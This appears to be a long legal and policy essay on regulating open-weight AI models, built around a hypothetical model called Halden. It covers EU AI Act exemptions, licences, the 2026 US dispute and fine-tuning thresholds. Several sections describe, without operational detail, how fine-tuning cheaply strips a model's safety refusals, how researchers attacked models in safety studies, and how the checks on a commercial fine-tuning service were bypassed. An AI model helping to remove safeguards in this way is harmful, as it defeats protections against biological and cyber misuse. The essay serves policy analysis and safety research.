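A developer releases a model with open weights when it publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and change. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI distribute leading models this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access instead. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and code secret, so the model is not necessarily fully open source.

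Suppose Halden's developer publishes the model's weights online. If Halden has 70 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, the download is 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Users can compress each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality. This reduces Halden to 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer. The largest open models need a server with several specialised chips, which a company can buy or rent.

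The developer of Halden cannot see what people ask the model on their own machines or how it answers, and does not know who has a copy. If the developer deletes the file from the website, downloaded copies still work, and if it publishes a corrected version, nobody has to switch. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in which technology companies defend open-weight models, concedes that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a dangerous model, but the order would not reach the copies on private computers.

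A company can also download an open model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling its customers where the model came from. A joint report by the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

### Use bans without the developer's logs

The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work applies to the call centre whether it rents Halden or downloads it. If one of its technicians builds a small tool that runs Halden on the recordings, the legal case may be simpler, because the company can no longer claim that it bought a product for taking minutes. Since it built the system for its own use, it is probably the provider as well as the deployer.

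Open weights make the banned use harder to detect. When the company used the meeting assistant, the integrator could keep logs that the company could not delete, and could close the account after a complaint. Now the only records are on the company's own server. Nobody advertises the tool, so an inspector cannot find it by reading sales pages. The authority needs a complaint from an employee, a tip from a technician or a search of the premises.

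The ban may still deter the company. In the earlier example, the ban deterred an employer as long as the chance of a fine was above 4%, so a rational employer would still obey if the loss of outside logs cut that chance from 10% to 5%, but not if it cut it to 3%. A legislature could require employers to keep records of the AI tools they use on staff, although an employer willing to break the ban might not keep them honestly.

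Publishing a model's weights removes nearly every obstacle that depended on somebody watching the person with the laboratory questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal that hosts should monitor for misuse does not help when the user is also the host. Computer crime already presents a similar problem. According to the House committees, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korean law forbids breaking into banks with or without AI, but if the attacker ran the model privately, DeepSeek had no account to close and no log to give the police.

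### Use restrictions in licences

Developers can attach conditions to a download. Some attach almost none. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits practically any use. Meta's licences for its Llama models forbid certain uses, including weapons development, and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Halden's developer could likewise forbid using the model to infer employees' emotions.

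Enforcing such a condition is normally up to the developer, because a licence is a private arrangement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may infringe copyright, which allows the owner to seek a court order as well as damages. That case concerned code written by people, and courts have not settled whether copyright also protects weights, which a training process produces automatically. If it does not, the licence works only as a contract. Contracts generally bind only the people who agreed to them, so the licence might not bind someone who copied Halden from a friend's drive.

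The developer also has to discover the breach and have a reason to sue. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms forbid military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little about it. In the call-centre case, Halden's developer would probably not pay lawyers to defend another company's employees, since the breach costs it nothing. Licence conditions work best against large, identifiable companies that want to stay on good terms with the developer, which are also the companies most likely to obey a use ban.

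### Capability limits end at publication

A company that offers Halden through accounts can combine refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring. Of these, only the refusals are part of the weights, and downstream developers can remove them with further training. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to decide whether the model without these safeguards is safe enough for anyone to own permanently.

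Open weights change which test result matters, because users can remove the safeguards. In the earlier trial, Halden multiplied novices' success by 2.5, above the developer's threshold of 2. Suppose that safeguards cut this to 1.1. Halden would then be below the threshold as a hosted service but above it as a download, so a law that treats open and closed models the same way could allow the hosted service and block the download. Testers of an open model also have to allow for tools and training methods that appear years later. A company can retest a model it hosts and withdraw it, but it can't withdraw weights it has published.

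If the bare model fails, the developer could publish a less capable version or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Anthropic also suggests that modular training strategies, which it has researched with the company AE Studio, could make open-weight models safer. If these methods confine dangerous knowledge to parts that a developer can remove before publication, a capability limit would no longer force developers to choose between withholding a model and releasing all its capabilities.

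Attackers who cannot get Halden may soon be able to get a foreign equivalent. According to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview, an American model, had been considered too dangerous for general release. Withholding it delayed public access to this one ability by about five months.

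The EU Act covers foreign developers that make models available in the EU, including by download. But a fine on a company with no European offices may be hard to collect, and by then people will already have the weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) therefore looks for control points other than the published weights.

Delaying attackers can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, restrictions on Halden cost honest users €100 million a year. If a foreign company publishes an equal model after five months, attackers and honest biologists can both switch to it, which ends the benefit of the restrictions and most of their cost. Any lasting benefit depends on what defenders do during those five months.

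### The EU's exemptions for open releases

The AI Act treats open systems and open models separately. It does not apply to AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or are subject to Article 50, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label certain AI-made content (quoted in Orrick, *The EU AI Act*, 2024). An open-source licence would therefore not protect a programmer who published a free tool for reading employees' emotions, or an employer who used it.

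The second exemption covers general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer qualifies if it releases the model under a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or a separate information package for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training material.

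Publishing a model's weights is not enough to qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that, under the Commission's non-binding guidance, the developer also must not make money from the model, and the licence must not limit the model to research or require very large users to obtain separate permission. Meta's Llama terms do not meet these conditions, and neither would the newer Chinese licences that, according to the House committees, require some large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements.

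The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, openness alone does not excuse such a model from the Act's duties. The 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation took more than 10^25 operations to train, so its developer would have all the systemic-risk duties even if the licence were as permissive as possible. The 70-billion-parameter model would normally remain exempt from the documentation duties.

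| Duty of the model's developer | Qualifying open release, no systemic risk | Open release with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, if based outside it | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy and summary of training material | Applies | Applies |
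| Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Does not apply | Applies |

It makes sense to excuse open models from documentation duties, because outsiders can examine a published model for themselves. That reason doesn't extend to safety tests, because outsiders can't undo a model's release. Some of the systemic-risk duties are poorly suited to open models, though. The developer must report serious incidents but has no logs in which to find them, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

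### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many defenders of open weights argue that only the marginal risk of a release should count, meaning the chance of harm with the release minus the chance without it. This comparison is fairer than asking whether Halden can help with a pathogen at all, since a library can help too. It also accounts for practical obstacles. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, objects that critics of open models assume downloading the weights is enough to reproduce a model's real-world performance. According to the summary of this argument in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an attacker also needs computing power and supporting tools.

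A limit on the risk that each release adds can fail because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.10% when attackers have no AI models, and a regulator forbids any release that adds more than 0.05 percentage points. Ten companies publish slightly better models one after another, and each adds 0.03 points. The regulator approves all ten, and the chance quadruples to 0.40%, even though each company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

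A regulator could instead measure every model against the original 0.10%. The first model would then pass, but the second would fail because it would bring the total increase to 0.06 points. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual rise only if the rule applies to everyone. If a foreign company has already published a model that raises the chance to 0.40%, withholding an equally capable Halden protects nobody and deprives honest users of a choice.

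The American state laws come close to a fixed baseline, because their exception for information available elsewhere does not cover information available from other general-purpose models. Halden's developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk just because a Chinese model poses it too. These laws require the developer to assess and disclose the risk, not to withhold the model, so the strict baseline places little burden on honest users. It would burden them more if the laws blocked releases.

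How long a limit stays effective depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. The second estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed. The five-month gap between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model falls between the two averages, but it concerns a single ability. Future gaps may be shorter or longer than any of these.

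Five months may be enough to repair a lot of software. The open letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers to detect and respond to threats. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replies that equal access is a bad outcome because attackers can do great damage before defenders finish patching. Defenders therefore need the better model first, which they can get through a staged release but not through immediate publication.

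A lag of five months would help much less in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The lag can therefore justify a temporary limit on hacking ability but do little about pathogens, unless governments use the time to strengthen physical controls such as screening DNA orders.

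### The American dispute of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated about equal to the best public models from early in the year, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). Within days, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions over distillation, alleging that foreign companies were stealing from American ones by training on their models' outputs.

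OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models at the time. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that the two companies' critics included David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the open letter, which 25 companies signed on 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. The list later grew to more than 250 organisations. The signatories argue that open weights let small companies use advanced AI without training their own models, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also think closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They ask the US government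 to avoid premature restrictions and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. Many of them have a commercial interest, since free models increase demand for chips, cloud services and software.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement published on the company's website on 27 July, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be useless against cyberattacks and biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main concern is that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models for its own army and police, which it could do without publishing the weights.

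Amodei supports three measures instead: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with much of the letter, including its call for targeted rules on distillation. But he does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants tests before release to settle these questions, and admits that testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective.

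In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) contends that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good. He regards distillation as learning from another model, not theft, and finds Anthropic's complaint about it hypocritical because the company had to pay a large settlement over pirated books. He also expects restrictions to lead to future software being built on Chinese infrastructure, because developers would use whichever open models remained available. The law firm Mishcon de Reya is less critical in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It finds the concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that limiting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It also defends legitimate uses that benefit from privacy, such as analysing sensitive data.

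Masnick's charge is stronger against the distillation measure than against mandatory testing, which would also apply to Anthropic's own models. But mandatory testing can still favor closed developers, because they can pass a test using safeguards that open developers cannot use, as the two Halden results show. A company that sells only closed models would benefit from that difference even if its safety argument were sincere and correct.

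In August, the White House chose almost the opposite approach from Amodei's. Its new framework asks developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for government testing before release, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Submission is voluntary, and open models from American companies are exempt. The exemption protects companies that are trying to compete with China, but it excludes from testing the models that developers cannot withdraw after release, as they could a closed model. The framework's text was still not public in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

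The federal government restricted some users instead of banning publication. On 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove existing ones, including other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. The main reason was the possible transfer of sensitive data to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of national security.

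The DeepSeek order binds deployers, but unlike an ordinary use ban, it depends on who made the model rather than what the agency does with it. It is fairly easy to enforce against agencies that obey instructions and keep lists of their software, though a renamed copy inside a supplier's product could escape notice. It does nothing to stop criminals from using the model. The concern about data is weaker when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own isolated server.

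Washington had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Whether weights are speech

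A ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Around 2000, American appeals courts held that the amendment covers computer source code, because programmers use code to communicate ideas. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish, so a rule requiring a licence to publish weights is more vulnerable to this challenge than a ban on using AI to read employees' emotions, which governs what an employer does.

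*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code because they work mainly as instructions for machines. People do not read a model's billions of numbers to learn what its developer thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

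An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, takes the opposite view, that language models are models of expressive activity with a strong claim to be "pure speech". A restriction based on their content would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing a biological attack is clearly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether a narrower law could prevent one equally well.

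Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It points out that a chatbot can express an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at the company holds, so its output is hard to describe as one person's message to another. It accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

Since the answer is uncertain, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. An older case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), suggests what these might involve. The Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, obtain prompt review by a court and carry the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. If the same rules applied to weights, Congress could not easily make Halden's developer prove that the model was safe before publishing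 it. The government would have to prove that the model was dangerous, which is much harder when tests can miss some of its abilities.

### Matching duties to knowledge and control

Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legislators often picture one company that makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards. Open development often does not work this way. Slater thinks each party's duties should reflect what it knows and controls, but does not want an exemption for everything called "open".

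His main example is a 2025 California law on children's safety, which requires operating system suppliers to collect users' ages when they set up an account and to pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, a free operating system, may have no user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code. After open-source developers objected, legislators revised it to exclude components and operating systems whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify them. Colorado took a similar approach.

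Under this principle, the developer in the Halden case would not have to monitor how strangers use downloaded copies. The duty not to read employees' emotions belongs to the call centre, because it controls the tool and knows why it records its staff. A law that made the developer responsible for every later use would in practice forbid open weights, because no developer could comply.

The principle justifies less leniency at the moment of release. Until then, Halden's developer has complete control over the model and knows more about it than anyone outside the company, and it chooses to give up that control. If lack of control excused developers from every duty, a company could avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away. Slater notes that open projects can include safety testing, so his argument is compatible with requiring tests before publication.

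dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* reaches a similar position by comparison with cars, where manufacturers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test and bars can lose their licences. Its author would allow governments to block the publication of weights, but only rarely. For an open model, the strongest duty then falls on the developer before release, and duties about particular uses fall on whoever runs the model afterwards.

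## How fine-tuning affects each kind of rule

Models often reach their users through a downstream developer, who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that another organisation trained. A law firm, for example, might train Halden further on its own contracts. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the model-hosting site Hugging Face held more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023, though not all of them modified a model.

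Downstream developers do much of the work of adapting general models to particular jobs. This creates a problem for capability limits, because the model people use may differ from the one its original developer tested.

### Adding abilities and weakening safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by giving it new capabilities or by weakening the safeguards on those it already has. In the earlier example, Halden multiplied novices' success by 1.1 with its safeguards and by 2.5 without them. A downstream developer who only removes the safeguards can raise the figure to at most 2.5, while one who trains Halden on new laboratory data might raise it to 3.5. Halden's developer can measure the 2.5 before release by testing the model without safeguards, but it would have to guess what data other people will use to find the 3.5.

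A finished model can gain new abilities with little additional compute. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The study used ordinary benchmarks and models that are now old, so its figures may not hold for virology today. They still suggest that the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to the modification's effect.

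Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove most of its safeguards cheaply and keep most of its abilities.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Researchers cited by Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could make models less safe, whether the user had the weights or worked through the developer's API. This may be because such datasets consist almost entirely of requests a model should answer, so the model gets little practice at refusing. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a company that adapts a model using people's ratings of its answers. If the training leaves out the warning signs of a psychological crisis, the model may give harmful advice to a suicidal user.

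Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification caused harm. Harm is hard to trace to a modification, and journalists reporting on misuse rarely mention whether someone had modified the model. Their clearest example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose modified versions have made deepfakes more realistic.

### Two studies of open models under attack

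A developer that publishes a model's weights can try to make the model hard to misuse even after fine-tuning, or it can find out how dangerous the model becomes when fine-tuned. Researchers published a study of each approach in August 2025.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of them, an automatic filter first removed text on topics related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those topics and did no worse in unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this attack, while earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually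 failed within a few dozen training steps.

The filtered models could still use dangerous facts that the researchers supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models were also small, and a larger one may be better at working out what the filter removed. Most important for a lawmaker, only the original developer can filter the data, and only before the main training begins, so a law that binds only downstream developers cannot produce this safeguard.

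OpenAI used the second approach before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, as Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI's researchers imitated a well-resourced attacker by fine-tuning the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method. The resulting model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

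This is the right kind of test for an open model, because it covers added abilities as well as missing safeguards. But o3 was a less demanding standard of comparison than it sounds. It had outscored expert virologists on written questions about laboratory work, so a model somewhat below it was not harmless. OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the test and made the decision. The result holds only for the data and methods that existed in mid-2025.

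### The EU's one-third rule

If a downstream developer makes Halden more dangerous, someone has to be responsible for the modified model. The EU AI Act recognises that people can fine-tune a model into a new one, but it does not settle who is then responsible, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission filled this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original.

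Consider the model from the earlier calculation, which has 70 billion parameters and took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. One-third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which is roughly the text of a thousand books, uses this much by the same formula:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is 50,000 times less than one-third of the original. Since the number of parameters stays the same, the rule amounts to a count of tokens, and the company would become a provider only if it trained the model on more than 5 trillion. The attackers in the *Deep Ignorance* study used at most 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion. Even that attack, which was long for such research, used about 600 times fewer tokens than one-third of the original training.

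A downstream developer may not know how much computation the original took. If it also can't estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed one:

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above | If the original compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | One-third of the original compute | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Systemic risk | One-third of the original compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

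These fallback limits are one-third of the thresholds at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose (10^23) or poses systemic risk (10^25). They are usually stricter than the ordinary rule. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the limit would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 if the original figure were unknown. The company fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would still use about 1/800 of that amount.

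The rule is just as lenient for the largest models. The 405-billion-parameter model took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so one-third of its compute is about 1.2 × 10^25. To reach that, a company would have to use more compute on the modification than the Act's threshold for a new model with systemic risk. Successive modifications may also fall outside the rule. If five companies in a row each added 20% of the original compute, they would double the total, but none would reach one-third on its own.

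The European Commission gives several reasons for the rule. Under EU product law, a product may count as new after an overhaul that changes its original performance, purpose or type, but not after every small repair. A modification large enough to cross the threshold probably uses a lot of new data, which makes it worthwhile to require a copyright policy and a summary of that data. A relative threshold also avoids penalising people who modify small models. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently cross the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

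These reasons are convincing for paperwork. A law firm that trains Halden on its contracts has little to tell the authorities about how Halden works, and thousands of such firms would otherwise have to write documents that nobody needs. The same reasons are much less convincing for safety, because a small modification can remove a safeguard that took the developer months to build.

The guidelines leave the authorities some discretion. The one-third threshold is only "an indicative criterion", and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The European Commission could argue that someone who raised Halden's effect on novices from 1.1 to 2.5 had made such a change, however little computation it took. But its *General FAQ* states the rule more firmly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than one-third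 of the original compute. A hobbyist accused of breaking the Act would quote that passage, and the Court of Justice might eventually have to decide.

The new provider's duties depend on the original model. If that model posed no systemic risk, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties. A modifier can also create a model with systemic risk, because the computation used to train the original counts towards the total. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 9 trillion tokens would bring its total just above 10^25 operations.

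Below the threshold, the original developer keeps its duties for its model. The Commission justifies transferring duties for modifications above it partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the risk. This implies that the developer can be expected to foresee the effects of some smaller changes. That is a good reason to require developers of open models to run a test like OpenAI's.

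Many companies fine-tune closed models by sending their data through an API, while the developer does the training on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights. The Commission indicates that control over the weights may then determine who counts as the modifier. If Halden's developer counts as the modifier, the tuned version is still the developer's own model, and its duties cover that version too. This makes sense because the developer can inspect the data, test the result and refuse to run it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that later answers from the AI Office also divide duties according to the extent of the modification and operational control.

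The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it. In May 2026, its publication page still had the July 2025 version.

### A changed purpose under Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act, under which the call centre could become a provider by ranking job applicants, transfers duties differently. It applies to AI systems, not models, and depends on whether someone has changed a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This test does not require measuring computation, and the change need not involve training.

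Suppose a recruitment firm buys the meeting assistant built on Halden and fine-tunes it on past job interviews so that it ranks applicants. The firm might use 10^18 operations, far too few to count under the one-third rule. It still becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must manage the system's risks, document it and arrange human oversight. It would have the same duties if it had rewritten the assistant's instructions to produce the rankings instead of fine-tuning it.

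The integrator's sales material could change this result. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidance from May 2026 treats a system as high-risk from the start if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. In that case, the integrator would already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the recruitment firm might be only a deployer. An integrator that wants to avoid a provider's duties has good reason to rule out recruitment in its terms.

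Article 25 normally requires the original provider to give the new one the information and technical access it needs to comply. Such an exclusion lifts this duty if it clearly specifies that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. The recruitment firm would then have to document another company's system without that company's help.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in employment until 2 December 2027. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the AI Office is also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modifications.

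Article 25 is a sensible rule for problems like the call centre's, where the danger comes from what a company does with a system. It does little about pathogens, because the Act's list of high-risk purposes includes areas such as employment, education and credit but not helping to make a weapon. A hobbyist who removes Halden's safeguards and publishes the result has used too little computation for the one-third rule to apply and has not adopted a purpose that Article 25 covers.

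### How California counts fine-tuning

California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold that counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and then uses another 6 × 10^24 to improve it. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model and the company has to comply with the law. Without this provision, the company could have stopped its main run just short of the threshold and labelled the rest of the training as fine-tuning.

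The provision does much less about fine-tuning by other companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold themselves. If a second company downloaded the unfinished model and spent the same 6 × 10^24 operations on it, the resulting model would be identical, but on a plain reading neither company would be a frontier developer. The first stopped below the threshold, and the second contributed only about 6% of the total. The company that fine-tunes on 100 million tokens is even further from being covered.

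SB 53 counts the total compute a developer uses to train a model, so the developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing the training into parts. The EU guidelines use a fraction of the original model's training compute to determine when another party's modification is large enough to count as a new model. Neither test detects a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect.

### Options for regulating downstream developers

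Williams and colleagues consider three ways to close this gap. Legislators could regulate downstream developers directly, require the original developer to guard against modifications, or rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

Voluntary guidance is the cheapest option. It could advise downstream developers to modify only models that come with proper documentation, to report incidents, and to retest a model if they suspect they have made it more dangerous. The original developer could supply the tests and list the modifications to avoid. Guidance would probably help a travel company that weakens Halden's refusals by accident, since the company does not want to run an unsafe chatbot. It would have no effect on someone who removes the refusals deliberately.

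Liability law adds a financial reason to be careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want the same test to decide who is a new provider under the AI Act and who is a new manufacturer under the directive, which would be simpler for companies. But if the common test were the one-third rule, almost no downstream developer would be liable as a manufacturer, so their proposal depends on a better test. They suggest combining a compute threshold with a structured check for new or increased risks.

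They also propose a practical way to assign blame. If the original developer keeps an unmodified copy of Halden, an expert can give it the input that led the modified version to do harm. If the unmodified copy answers safely, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one trial may not be enough, but repeated trials would usually show a pattern.

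Liability fails in the cases that matter most for a capability limit, for the reasons Shavell gave. A hobbyist who modifies a model cannot pay for the harm an epidemic causes, and victims may never learn which modified model the attacker used. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which includes many of the modified models online.

A duty on the original developer would build on existing practice. Many large companies already monitor how customers fine-tune their models, limit what customers may change, and allow for later improvements when they assess a model's abilities. Suppose Halden's developer expects fine-tuning to increase the model's effect on novices by up to 25%. To stay within its threshold of 2, the bare model would have to score 1.6 or less, because 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. A model that scored 1.8 would fail, although it would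 pass a test that made no allowance for fine-tuning.

The 25% margin is hard to choose. A margin that is too low protects nobody, but a developer that sets it high enough to cover every possible modification may never publish a useful model. Williams and colleagues also warn that developers might forbid harmless modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods. A company could avoid a ban on training with certain data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Researchers have got past the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4, so control through an API is also incomplete. Most of these controls do not work at all for models with open weights, so developers of those models have to rely on the test before release.

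If rules applied directly to downstream developers, an authority could act against whoever made a dangerous change, but there may be too many developers to oversee. If only 1% of the 900,000 models on Hugging Face required documentation, officials would have 9,000 files to read. Many small firms could not afford to comply, and some would reasonably expect that nobody would check. They may also lack the knowledge to assess a model they did not train, particularly if they can access it only through an API.

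Aviation regulators handle a similar problem by classifying modifications by their effect. In America and the EU, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes face much lighter requirements. The principle applies well to AI, but enforcement would be harder because anyone can modify a model at home and distribute copies anonymously, whereas an aircraft has a registered owner and has to land where regulators can find it.

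Williams and colleagues propose regulating downstream developers only if the original model is already regulated. The downstream developer must also have significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have another reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks from a dangerous field, or heavy use of computation. Covered developers would have to register the modification and show that it is safe enough, for instance because only a few people in a secure environment can use the model.

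The table applies this test and the two EU rules to five hypothetical modifications of Halden, assuming that Halden is a regulated model.

| Modification | One-third rule | Article 25 | Test proposed by Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A travel company tunes Halden on old emails and weakens its refusals without noticing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless someone had warned it |
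| A hobbyist removes the safeguards on purpose and publishes the result | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A biotech firm makes Halden much better at virology and keeps the safeguards | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| A recruitment firm tunes the meeting assistant to rank applicants | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A rival continues the training with 40% of the original compute | Covered | Not covered | Possibly covered |

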